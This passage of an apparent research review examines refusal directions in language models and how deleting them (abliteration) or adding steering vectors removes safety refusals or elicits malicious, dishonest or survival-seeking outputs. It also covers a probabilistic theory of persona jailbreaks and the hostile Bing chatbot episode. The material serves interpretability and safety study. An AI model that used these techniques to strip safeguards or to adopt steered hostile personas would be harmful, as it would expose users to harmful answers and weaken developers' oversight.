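The proof assumes that nothing rescales the output of a matrix before it joins the residual stream. Some architectures rescale it, and according to *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, part of the deleted direction can then come back. In the example above, halving the second number of (0.8, −0.6) gives (0.8, −0.3), whose component along u is 0.24 instead of 0.

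### What deletion did to thirteen models

The 13 models had between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama-2 and Llama-3 families. Arditi and colleagues tested them on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and found that the unedited models refused nearly all of them. Deleting the direction sharply reduced refusals. The researchers searched the answers for refusal phrases and had a separate classifier judge whether each answer was safe. For Llama-3 8B, the share of answers judged safe fell from 97% to 15%, so the edited model was not just omitting refusal phrases.

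Adding r while the models answered 100 harmless instructions made them start refusing those too. Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Together, the two experiments are good evidence that the direction is a cause of refusal and doesn't just accompany it.

The edit had little effect on most tests of general ability. These are the changes in percentage points for the largest model of each family:

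| Model | General knowledge (MMLU) | Science questions (ARC) | School mathematics (GSM8K) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | +0.1 | +0.2 | −0.7 | −2.4 |
| Yi 34B | −1.4 | +0.7 | +0.5 | −3.5 |
| Llama-2 70B | +0.1 | −0.2 | +1.5 | −1.0 |
| Llama-3 70B | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.4 | −2.3 |
| Qwen 72B | −0.7 | −0.4 | +0.8 | −1.4 |

Qwen 7B lost 6.3 points in school mathematics, the largest drop outside TruthfulQA. TruthfulQA scores fell in all 13 models, by 1.0 to 5.9 points. The test includes questions about conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where a good answer often has to contradict the user. For example, when asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama-3 8B rejected the premise, while the edited copy suggested reasons for the secrecy. Deleting the direction seems to have made the model less likely to contradict the user,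 as well as less likely to refuse.

The edited Llama-3 8B could still write out a refusal when asked to repeat one, so the edit had not simply blocked certain words. When asked which of five requests it should accept, it also chose the same two as the original model, although its reasons for rejecting the others made little sense. This suggests that the deleted direction was not the model's only means of telling good from bad. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that deleting the direction left a model's answers to multiple-choice questions essentially unchanged.

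Deleting the direction did not remove every obstacle to harmful answers either. On 159 requests from another test set, HarmBench, the edited Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% with no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which asks for safe answers. The same prompt made little difference to an edited Qwen 14B, which gave harmful answers to 78.0% with that prompt and 84.3% with Qwen's own system prompt. Llama-2 could evidently still follow a safety instruction without the deleted direction.

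### One direction or several

The phrase "a single direction" can mean that one direction is enough to control refusal, or that no other direction controls it. Arditi and colleagues' experiments support the first meaning, and most of the later criticism is about the second.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for refusal directions by optimisation instead of subtracting averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until adding it caused refusal and deleting it removed refusal without changing answers to harmless requests. The resulting directions reduced the damage to TruthfulQA scores by about 40% on average, so part of that damage came from how Arditi and colleagues estimated the direction.

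They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of all the combinations

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ ≥ 0 and at least one above 0

where the vectors b₁ to bₙ are at right angles to one another. The λs can't be negative because a negative amount of a refusal direction could work against the others. The search found cones of up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested. Within the Qwen family, larger models supported cones of more dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, though, more of the directions sampled from a cone worked badly.

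Deleting one of two perpendicular directions can still affect the other. The component along the other direction stays the same at that layer, but later layers use the whole vector as input, so their outputs may change. Wollschläger and colleagues found that deleting either of two perpendicular refusal directions in Gemma 2 2B weakened the other in later layers. They therefore required that deleting one direction not change how strongly the other appears at any layer, and still found several directions that met this stricter condition. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting four or more of these together removed refusal more effectively than deleting the difference-in-means direction.

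This is fairly strong evidence that refusal has more than one mechanism. However, the search required examples of the target answers, which the researchers produced by adding or deleting the difference-in-means direction. They acknowledge that using the same targets every time may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Cones are hard to reconcile with the idea of a single distinction with a sign, because if refusal occupies a five-dimensional region, there is no single line along which to reflect it. They don't make removal much harder in practice, since many directions in the cone work when deleted on their own. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* makes the same point about this whole line of research, that refusal having many dimensions does not imply that more than one must be deleted.

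### What different kinds of refusal share

Models also decline harmless requests, for instance because a question is incomplete or asks for something the model can't do. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) used three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and computed a separate difference-in-means direction for each of 11 categories, including hate speech, professional advice, incomplete questions and harmless requests that sound dangerous.

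In Gemma 2 9B, the cosine between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, so 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Directions this far apart are clearly different, but they can still share a large component. Suppose all 11 had a cosine of exactly 0.5 with one another. Each could be written as the sum of a shared vector and a private one of equal length, with all the private vectors at right angles to each other and to the shared one. Averaging the 11 directions would keep the shared vector and shrink the private part, so the average would have a cosine of about 0.96 with the shared vector.

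At the strengths that Joad and colleagues report, adding any of the 11 directions to Gemma's activations made it refuse at least 92% of the requests it should refuse and at least 93% of those it should answer. Which direction was added mostly affected the wording of the refusals. A direction from incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion, and one from questions that treat the model as a person made it stress that it was not human. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) similarly found that one direction led models to plead ignorance and another led them to cite safety.

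Deletion gave less consistent results. According to Joad and colleagues, deleting a safety direction removed most refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the incomplete, unanswerable or unsupported requests. Yet in a pooled test of all the categories, deleting the direction from their core safety set turned only 1.8% of Gemma's refusals into answers, 12.5% of Qwen's and 14.1% of Llama's. It is hard to see how both results can be right, and the pooled figures are far below what Arditi and colleagues reported. Deleting a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 categories turned many more refusals into answers, at 81.1% for Gemma, 87.1% for Qwen and 69.5% for Llama. The mixture may have worked because averaging removed whatever was peculiar to each category, as in the example with the shared vector.

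Joad and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of them active at once. The researchers found a small core of features common to all 11 categories and a larger set that appeared in only one or a few. *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar structure in Llama 3 8B, where one dominant direction governs refusal and smaller ones, for features such as role-playing, strengthen or weaken it.

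Much of the disagreement goes away once researchers specify which refusals they mean. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) found that deleting one direction is enough to suppress refusals that come from safety training. Refusal in general contexts had a more complicated structure, and deleting a direction there made the answers much less coherent. The original claim therefore holds up reasonably well for safety refusals if it means that one direction can control them, but not if it means that the model has only one mechanism for them.

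The shared component matters more to West and Aydin's argument than the number of directions. Joad and colleagues found that the directions for safety refusals resemble one another more than they resemble those for refusing incomplete questions, where the model isn't avoiding anything bad. Yet adding the direction for incomplete questions made Gemma refuse nearly everything, as did adding the one for hate speech. The shared component therefore seems to separate declining from answering more than good from bad.

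### Recognising harm without refusing

A model could in principle recognise that a request is harmful and answer it anyway. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models represent harmfulness separately from refusal. The two usually occur together, because models mostly refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so the informative cases are the mistakes, where a model answers a harmful request or refuses a harmless one.

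Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at two points in the prompt. At the last token of the user's request, the activations for harmful requests that the model went on to answer resembled those for other harmful requests. At the very end of the prompt, after the markers that close the user's turn, they resembled those for other requests that the model was about to answer. The activations reflected harmfulness at the first point and the decision to refuse at the second. In Llama 2, the directions they extracted at the two points had a cosine similarity of only about 0.1. *HARC* (2026) also found harmfulness and refusal directions to be nearly at right angles at the layer where they differ most.

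Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to tell them apart. They asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm and told it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

The second half of this test is less conclusive than the first. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* objected that answering "No" is not the same as declining to answer, so the refusal direction may not control refusal. The researchers replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly triggering words that express refusal in context. "No" could be one of those words here. If so, the unchanged answer doesn't prove that the model's assessment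 of harm stayed the same, although it still shows that the two directions do different things.

When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, the internal signal of harmfulness barely changed. They also found that refusal directions were more consistent across categories of risk than harmfulness directions, so the decision to refuse is easier to isolate than anything close to a concept of "bad". Reversing the harmfulness direction would not obviously give a model bad values either, because a model that misclassifies a harmful request as harmless and therefore helps still has the goal of being helpful.

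### Moral judgement and refusal

In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) studied a broader distinction between right and wrong, mainly in OLMo-3 7B, whose developer publishes copies saved at many stages of training. Reblitz-Richardson found a set of moral directions by comparing activations on moral and neutral texts from three datasets, then followed them through training. Early in pre-training, these directions already had a cosine similarity of 0.869 with those in the finished base model, and by the end it was 0.999. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated them by about 40 degrees, and later stages barely changed them.

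The aligned model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 with a direction computed in the same way from the base model. Alignment training thus seems to have built most of the refusal direction, while the model had learned its moral distinctions earlier. That earlier learning is a problem for the step in West and Aydin's argument where alignment training isolates good and bad.

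Arditi and colleagues concluded instead that safety training reuses an existing direction, because harmful and harmless requests already differed along the chat model's refusal direction in the four corresponding base models they tested. The two findings are compatible. A base model's activations for harmful and harmless requests can differ somewhat along the later refusal direction even if they differ most along another direction, and a cosine of 0.155 is still well above the 0.012 expected for unrelated directions.

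Deleting the refusal direction from OLMo-3 reduced its refusal rate from 25% to zero and changed its accuracy on moral judgements by only 0.02. In a second experiment, Reblitz-Richardson copied parts of the activations between matched requests that called for opposite moral verdicts. Copying only the part along 16 moral directions reproduced 66% of the full effect on moral judgement but only 24% of the effect on refusal, so most of what determined refusal lay outside those directions. However, the experiment used just 42 pairs of requests, and the confidence interval for the difference between the two percentages includes zero. OLMo-3 is also not an ideal subject because it rarely refuses.

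In Llama-3.1 8B, by contrast, a similar swap carried over 85% of the effect on refusal and 79% of the effect on moral judgement, so refusal appeared to draw on moral content broadly. Deleting Llama's refusal direction also reduced its accuracy on moral judgements from 0.75 to 0.60, while deleting random directions left it at about 0.75. These results suggest that refusal is more closely tied to the distinction between good and bad in Llama than in OLMo-3. But the deletion did not reverse Llama's moral judgement, since with two possible verdicts, reversing every original answer would have lowered accuracy to about 0.25.

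## Steering a model towards opposite values

Deleting the refusal direction removes only one of a model's reactions, but the attacker in West and Aydin's argument wants the model to express different values. The usual way to attempt this is to add a steering vector to the model's activations or subtract one.

### Vectors made from opposed answers

West and Aydin rely on contrastive activation addition, which Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues introduced in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023). The method starts from multiple-choice questions with two options, one showing a behaviour and the other its opposite. One question, for example, asks whether the model consents to a change in how it speaks. The researchers gave the model each question twice, ending once with the letter of each option, and recorded the activations at that letter. The steering vector is the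 average difference:

v = average of [activation(question + answer showing the behaviour) − activation(question + opposite answer)]

The two texts differ only in the final letter, so the topic and the wording cancel out.

This definition shows why changing the vector's sign might reverse a behaviour. If m₊ and m₋ are the average activations for the two kinds of answer, then v = m₊ − m₋, and subtracting v from an activation at m₊ moves it to m₋. But subtracting v from an activation already at m₋ moves it past m₋, as happens when researchers subtract the refusal vector from the activations for a harmless request.

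Panickssery and colleagues tested seven behaviours on the chat versions of Llama 2. The first three columns of numbers give the average probability, over 50 new questions, that the 13-billion-parameter model assigned to the answer showing the behaviour. The last three give GPT-4's ratings, out of 10, of how much the 7-billion-parameter model's written answers showed the behaviour.

| Behaviour | Choice: v subtracted | Choice: no steering | Choice: v added | Written: v subtracted | Written: no steering | Written: v added |
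|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinating with other AIs | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.94 |
| Accepting correction | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.83 | 2.30 | 2.82 | 4.70 |
| Making up facts | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.78 | 2.60 | 3.28 | 3.84 |
| Preferring immediate rewards | 0.44 | 0.49 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 1.65 | 4.38 |
| Wanting to survive | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.63 | 4.28 | 4.75 | 5.66 |
| Agreeing with the user | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 1.26 |
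| Refusing | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.86 | 4.60 | 4.62 | 4.62 |

A complete reversal would turn a probability p into about 1 − p. Adding the vector came close to this for survival, which went from 0.35 to 0.63. Subtracting it also came close for accepting correction, but that probability was already near 0.5. Refusing and coordinating with other AIs, which started furthest from 0.5, both stayed on their original side of it.

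Steering did not change refusal in written answers at all, even though deleting the refusal direction does. This is probably because the steering vector comes from the letters of multiple-choice answers, and a vector that changes which letter a model picks does not always change what it writes. Arditi and colleagues computed the refusal direction from the requests themselves.

Stronger steering made the text noticeably worse, so the researchers limited its strength. Even limited steering could still lower performance on a general-knowledge test with two options per question. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the correct answer a probability of 0.63 without steering and 0.57 in the worst case. Guessing would give 0.5, so the worst case removed almost half of the model's advantage over guessing.

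Vectors computed from the Llama 2 base model also steered the chat model, so at least some of the representations they act on existed before alignment training.

### Extracting a trait such as malice

A persona vector is computed from whole answers instead of single letters. Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced the method in 2025. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), by Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues including Robert West, adapted it to follow four traits through the training of OLMo-3 7B.

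To extract a trait, the researchers write one prompt that brings it out and one that suppresses it, and have the model answer the same questions under both. A judge model rates every answer from 0 to 100, once for the trait and once for coherence, and the researchers discard answers that fall short on either. They average the activations over the words of the remaining answers in each group and subtract one average from the other. To measure the effect of steering, they ask neutral questions that had no part in making the vector:

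effect = trait score with steering − trait score without steering

The "evil" trait is defined as actively seeking to harm or manipulate people. For instance, when asked about a neighbour's lost wallet, an evil character keeps the cash and returns the wallet empty.

In one test on the base model, steering raised the evil score by an average of 11.2 points from 1.5, with a standard deviation of 26.5. The average and spread would be the same if about 15% of the answers gained 74 points each and the rest did not change. The vector probably made a minority of answers clearly malicious and had little effect on the others.

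Moskvoretskii and colleagues could extract the evil direction after only 0.22% of pre-training, so alignment did not create it. Vectors from early pre-training still steered the finished aligned model. Supervised fine-tuning seemed to make the model easier to steer towards evil, and DPO then made it harder. The researchers attribute the rise to easier extraction from fine-tuned models, but this can't explain the rise in tests where every vector came from the base model. A change in question format might explain it, because they gave the base model the questions as stories about a third person and gave them to the later versions as ordinary chat. The fall after DPO is more informative because all the versions compared used the chat format. This fall goes against the strong claim, at least for this model and trait.

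### A vector from insecure code

Emergent misalignment is broad bad behaviour that appears after a model is trained on a narrow kind of bad example. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried to transfer it to a model without changing the model's weights. They fine-tuned a copy of the model on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code, then ran the original and the copy on the same requests. They used the average difference between the two models' activations as a steering vector, which they added to the original model.

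They tested six aligned models on two sets of harmful requests, the 313 in StrongREJECT and the 300 in HEx-PHI. An answer counted if a judge found it harmful and gave it more than 50 out of 100 for coherence. These are the percentages of such answers:

| Model | StrongREJECT: original | StrongREJECT: fine-tuned copy | StrongREJECT: steered | HEx-PHI: original | HEx-PHI: fine-tuned copy | HEx-PHI: steered |
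|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

Steering produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning in every comparison. For Qwen3.5 27B, the harmful answers from steering covered all 16 categories in the two tests, from disinformation to financial advice. The steered models' answers were also more relevant to the questions. The steered Qwen's harmful StrongREJECT answers scored 11 out of 100 for irrelevant programming content, compared with 40 for the fine-tuned copy's.

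The differences between models are large but hard to interpret. Qwen2.5-Coder, which steering changed most, is a programming model, so it may have been more sensitive to a vector from programming data. The researchers also did not steer all six models at the same layers, and the choice of layers strongly affects the results. Even with the same steering strength and layers, Qwen3.5 27B scored 23.3% on StrongREJECT in the main comparison and 33.5% in a later one, so its 3.5-point lead over the fine-tuned copy may mean little.

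Stronger steering did not always produce more harmful answers. In a test of five increasing strengths on Qwen3.5 27B, the share of answers that were both coherent and harmful went from 0.3% to 8.6%, 37.4%, 12.8% and finally zero. It fell to zero because the strongest steering turned all but 4 of the model's 313 answers into gibberish, not because the model had become safe again.

Almost any disturbance might weaken refusal to some degree. Cao and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2025), who found that even random vectors made models comply with more harmful requests. To check for this, Cao and colleagues made a second vector in the same way from secure code, and it produced no harmful answers on either test. This suggests that the content of the insecure code mattered. But they did not rescale the two vectors to the same length, so the secure-code vector may also have disturbed the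 model less.

A steering vector's overlap with the refusal direction also explains part of the damage to safety. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) reports that earlier work found more damage when the overlap was greater. Removing the overlap did not fully restore safety, so something else must contribute.

The bigger problem is that both tests consist of requests a model should refuse, so a model can fail them simply by being too compliant. Emergent misalignment usually refers to malicious answers that nobody asked for, and a model with that problem may still refuse direct requests for harm, as Cao and colleagues themselves point out. Their results are better evidence that a model has stopped refusing than that it has become generally malevolent.

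Steering may also draw mostly on answers that an aligned model would give anyway, only very rarely. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, steered copies of aligned models to become unsafe, collected their answers, and weighted each harmful one by

probability under the original model / probability under the steered copy

The weighted averages agreed with estimates made from 10 to 20 times as many answers from the original models. The weighting works well only if the two models' harmful answers overlap a lot.

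### Which behaviours move, and whether separation matters

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) compares steering Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours with asking for each behaviour in the prompt. On a scale from 0 to 100 for how well the answers showed the behaviour, steering did about as well as prompting for personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) and for "misalignment behaviours" such as deception and power-seeking (71.3 against 69.4). It did much worse for stock characters such as pirates (67.1 against 88.7) and worst for public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1). Bas and Novak argue that this is because steering can change a model's disposition but can't supply the facts that a role requires.

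The paper describes misalignment behaviours as among the most steerable, and reports that steering raised the score for making things up by over 60 points compared with prompting. But in another experiment, misalignment behaviours peaked at lower scores than stock characters and formatting habits, and faded sooner as steering grew stronger. The ranking therefore seems to depend on the strength of the steering. For psychopathy, perhaps the closest of the 50 behaviours to general malevolence, steering Llama worked less well than prompting it.

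Steering also produced worse answers than prompting. Average coherence was 49 with steering and about 88 with prompting, while relevance to the question was 44 with steering and around 80 with prompting. Some of the high scores may therefore come from off-topic answers, which is especially likely with a trait like making things up.

Steered text can be fluent and still contain errors. Niranjan, Jaidka and Yeo (2025), in *On the Limitations of Steering in Language Model Alignment*, steered GPT-2 XL, a small model from 2019, towards impartiality. In a story about a hiring decision, the steered model chose a candidate on merit instead of religion. But in a story about a trial, it overcorrected and made the defendant a stranger to his own case. In a third, about a student election, it turned a Black male candidate into the first Asian-American woman to be president of the university. Three sample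 outputs from an old model can't show how common such errors are, but they show that removing a bias doesn't ensure that the model keeps the facts straight.

West and Aydin's figure implies that steering should work best when the activations for two opposing values form separate groups. Bas and Novak seem to contradict this, as they found almost no correlation (−0.045) between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours. This would be a serious problem for West and Aydin's account if Bas and Novak had measured separation properly. However, they describe their measure in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in trait scores, and neither version accounts for how widely each group is spread.

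The spread matters because a large gap between two averages says little if both groups are scattered across it. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, used a measure that includes it:

signal-to-noise ratio = (distance between the averages)² / (variance of the first group + variance of the second group)

Suppose the averages are 4 apart. If each group has a variance of 1, the ratio is 16 / 2 = 8 and the groups hardly overlap. If each has a variance of 64, the ratio is 16 / 128 = 0.125 and the groups mostly overlap.

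Across six models and 38 datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering shifted the model's preference between two answers. A second measure, which ignores the vector's length and depends only on whether individual pairs of answers differ in the same direction, correlated nearly as strongly, so vector length alone does not explain the result. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) likewise found that behaviours with better-separated activations could be steered more reliably in Llama 2 7B.

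I would not call this a confirmation of West and Aydin's picture yet, but it does favour it over Bas and Novak's result.

Both studies used only multiple-choice questions and compared different behaviours, whereas West and Aydin compare a well-aligned model with a poorly aligned one. To test their claim, researchers would have to measure whether alignment training raises the signal-to-noise ratio for a value, and whether steering against that value then becomes easier.

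To explain the correlation, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known feature direction and computed steering vectors from them. The higher the signal-to-noise ratio, the more closely the computed vector tended to match the true direction, with a rank correlation of 0.91. A well-separated value may therefore be easier to steer mainly because the attacker can find its direction more accurately.

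### Steering a misaligned model back

Defenders can use the same methods. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B, an aligned model, 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and a user asked about it. They instructed the model to report truthfully in one system prompt and to deflect in another. They then trained a simple classifier to distinguish the model's activations under the two prompts, which gave them a direction for honesty, u, and a boundary, b, between honest and dishonest activations.

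They compared three ways of steering. The first adds the same vector everywhere. The other two act only on an activation x whose component along u, written p, is below the boundary. One moves the component to a chosen honest value s, and the other reflects it across the boundary:

x′ = x + (s − p) u

x′ = x + 2(b − p) u

For example, if b = 1 and p = −2, the reflection changes the component from −2 to 4. Of these methods, reflection comes closest to a true sign inversion, but it only moves activations from the dishonest side to the honest one. The full method can also push an activation past its mirror image.

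The model scored 93 out of 100 for honesty with the truthful prompt, but 24 with the prompt that asked for deflection. The fixed vector raised the lower score to 75, the chosen value to 77 and the reflection to 62. On a general-knowledge test, the unsteered model scored 82.2%. The reflection lowered this by only about 3 points, compared with about 13 for the fixed vector and 16 for the chosen value. The chosen value did so badly because ordinary text often fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept changing activations that didn't need correcting.

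The researchers then fine-tuned a copy of the model on risky financial advice, which raised its rate of misaligned answers from zero to 40.7%. Steering the copy with the original model's honesty vector reduced the rate to 24.2% with the chosen value and 20.8% with the reflection. On a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, steering raised the copy's honesty score from 46.2% to 79.4% and 74.6% respectively, compared with 56.3% for the original model. The steered copy was thus more honest than the original, but it still gave misaligned answers more than a fifth of the time, because the fine-tuning had damaged more than its honesty.

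Herbster and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning did not rotate the honesty direction, but their result doesn't quite establish this, because a vector can steer a model without closely matching its current direction. The earliest persona vectors that Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted still steered the finished model, although their cosine similarity to the final vectors was only about 0.3.

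Steering towards honesty also changed models' behaviour over a longer task. In a game where two impostors have to deceive the other players, steering the impostors this way raised the other players' win rate from 49% to 95% with the chosen value and to 80% with the reflection. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) used steering to repair a model's behaviour in a role-play. Gemma 2 27B, prompted to play a sadist, described cruelty with relish. When steered towards its usual assistant persona, it declined to advise on the subject.

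### Which kind of reversal steering achieves

Refusal removal is by far the best supported of the three outcomes. Steering has made several families of models comply with harmful requests, although deleting the refusal direction is usually a cleaner method.

The evidence that steering can give a model the opposite stance is weaker. A political vector is fairly easy to compute. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), which aims to reduce bias, trains a classifier to separate the activations for left-leaning and right-leaning prompts and uses the classifier's weights as the vector. But when Liu and colleagues steered models that had been trained to prefer a party, fewer than a third of the answers flipped. Steering can reverse individual answers, especially where a model has no firm preference, but these experiments do not show that it can reliably reverse a firm one.

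For general malevolence, the most relevant tests use harmless questions, because a harmful answer to one can't be mere compliance. Steering with the evil persona vector produced some harmful answers to such questions. Cao and colleagues also describe an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan (2025), in which vectors that steered a model towards vulnerable code also produced harmful answers to unrelated open-ended questions. An example in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) is less clear. Gemma 3 27B refused to play an evil character until the researchers steered it, and then played it enthusiastically. Since the prompt had already asked for the evil character, steering may only have removed the refusal.

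Steering can therefore make an aligned model give malevolent answers to ordinary questions, at least some of the time. But none of these experiments tested a model steered towards malice on a long task, as Herbster and colleagues did with honesty, so they don't show whether such a model would pursue harmful ends or only talk about them.

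## Jailbreaks as amplification of behaviour that training left behind

Steering requires access to a model's activations, but the second method West and Aydin describe requires only a prompt. Their main example is the persona attack, in which a user persuades a model to play a character with different values. In one such attack, in February 2023, a *New York Times* reporter talked with Bing's chatbot for several hours. The chatbot wrote that it wanted to destroy whatever it liked, that it could hack into any system and that it just wanted to love the reporter.

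One explanation is that training made the hostile character improbable without removing it, and the conversation made it probable again. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a set of theorems, called Behavior Expectation Bounds, in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. West and Aydin cite these theorems in support of the strong claim.

Not all jailbreaks involve a persona. Wang and colleagues found a feature in a model's activations that detected persona jailbreaks with an AUROC of 0.96 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). It responded less to jailbreaks that disguise the purpose of the request without changing the model's character. The theorems below fit persona jailbreaks more naturally.

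### A model as a mixture of two parts

Wolf and colleagues write the probability that a model gives to a text as a sum of two parts:

P(text) = α · P₋(text) + (1 − α) · P₊(text)

P₋ is the ill-behaved part of the model and P₊ is the well-behaved part. The split is like sorting the training text into hostile sources and everything else. Each sentence has a score from −1 to +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and the model's alignment on that behaviour is the average score of the sentences it writes. The weight α is the share of the ill-behaved part before anyone enters a prompt, and successful alignment training makes it small.

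A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes odds in Bayes' rule:

weight of P₋ / weight of P₊ = α / (1 − α) × P₋(prompt) / P₊(prompt)

If the ill-behaved part is much more likely than the well-behaved part to produce the text of the prompt, the model's next sentence will probably come from the ill-behaved part, even if α was tiny. This follows from conditional probability in any mixture, so it requires no assumption about what a model believes.

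The theorems use three more quantities:

- β measures how easy it is to tell the two parts apart. If P₋ writes a text sentence by sentence, each new sentence raises log(P₋ / P₊) by more than β on average.
- γ is a negative score that describes how bad the ill-behaved part is. Its average score is γ or lower after every possible prompt.
- ε is the remaining gap. An attack succeeds if the whole model's average score falls below γ + ε.

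### How long the prompt has to be

According to the first theorem, a prompt that succeeds in this sense exists with a length of

(log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4) / β sentences

where the logarithms are natural. The proof has two steps. First, if P₋ writes n sentences, log(P₋ / P₊) exceeds βn on average, so at least one text of n sentences must exceed it too. Second, after a prompt s, the average score of the whole model differs from that of P₋ by at most

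2 × (1 − α) / α × P₊(s) / P₋(s)

This gap is below ε if P₊(s) / P₋(s) is at most αε/4. Reaching that ratio takes log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4 units of evidence, and each sentence provides β units.

Suppose that ε is 0.1, log 1/α is 20 and β is 5. The ill-behaved part then starts with a weight of about two in a billion, but each sentence multiplies its odds by e⁵, or about 148. After four sentences the two parts are equally likely, and the guaranteed length is only slightly longer. Alignment training could change this result in either direction:

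| Case | log 1/α | β | Guaranteed length in sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 20 | 5 | 4.7 |
| Training lowers α only | 40 | 5 | 8.7 |
| Training lowers α and raises β fivefold | 40 | 25 | 1.7 |

In the second case, the better-aligned model needs a longer prompt, but in the third it needs a shorter one, as the strong claim would predict. The break-even point is a β of about 9.2, so training that squares the already tiny α can still shorten the prompt if it nearly doubles β. Only measurements of α and β can show which outcome occurs. Even those measurements would not show how hard a real attack is, because the formula gives a length at which a successful prompt must exist, and shorter ones may also exist.

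Wolf and colleagues extend the result to three common precautions. If a developer puts an aligning prompt before the user's text, the user has to add text roughly in proportion to the length of that prompt. In a conversation, the model's own good replies count as evidence for the well-behaved part, so the user has to write more than in a single prompt. A developer can generate n answers and show only the best-scoring one, but this adds only (log n) / β sentences to what the user has to write. With β at 5, choosing the best of 100 answers adds less than one sentence. The result for conversations may also explain why the Bing reporter had to persist for so long, and why the chatbot then stayed hostile, since its hostile replies would count as evidence for the badly behaved part. This is a guess, because nobody measured the probabilities in that conversation.

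### Measurements on Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on Llama 2 13B chat, mainly with two behaviours, agreeableness and opposition to immigration. Because nobody can extract the ill-behaved part from a real model, the researchers fine-tuned a copy on disagreeable or anti-immigration statements as a stand-in. They used this copy to generate prompts, fed them to the chat model a sentence at a time, and measured the KL divergence between the two models' next sentences. If the theory is right, the divergence should start near log 1/α, fall by β with each sentence and then level off close to zero.

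It did roughly that. For agreeableness, the fitted line implied a flip in behaviour after about three sentences. When the researchers sampled 32 answers after each sentence of ten prompts and classified them by hand, the answers turned bad at about the same point. Adding an aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they estimate log 1/α at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20.

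They repeated the experiment on the base model and estimated a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. This difference is the main empirical support for the idea that alignment training makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to single out. But after one sentence, the base model was already giving bad answers, while the chat model's answers were all still good. A higher β may have made the chat model change more abruptly, but it didn't make bad answers easier to elicit from it than from the base model.

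The comparison is also flawed because the two models received prompts in different formats. In the base model's format, similar statements did not make the chat model misbehave at all, which is why the researchers could use it as the well-behaved model in another experiment. Some of the fivefold difference may therefore come from the format.

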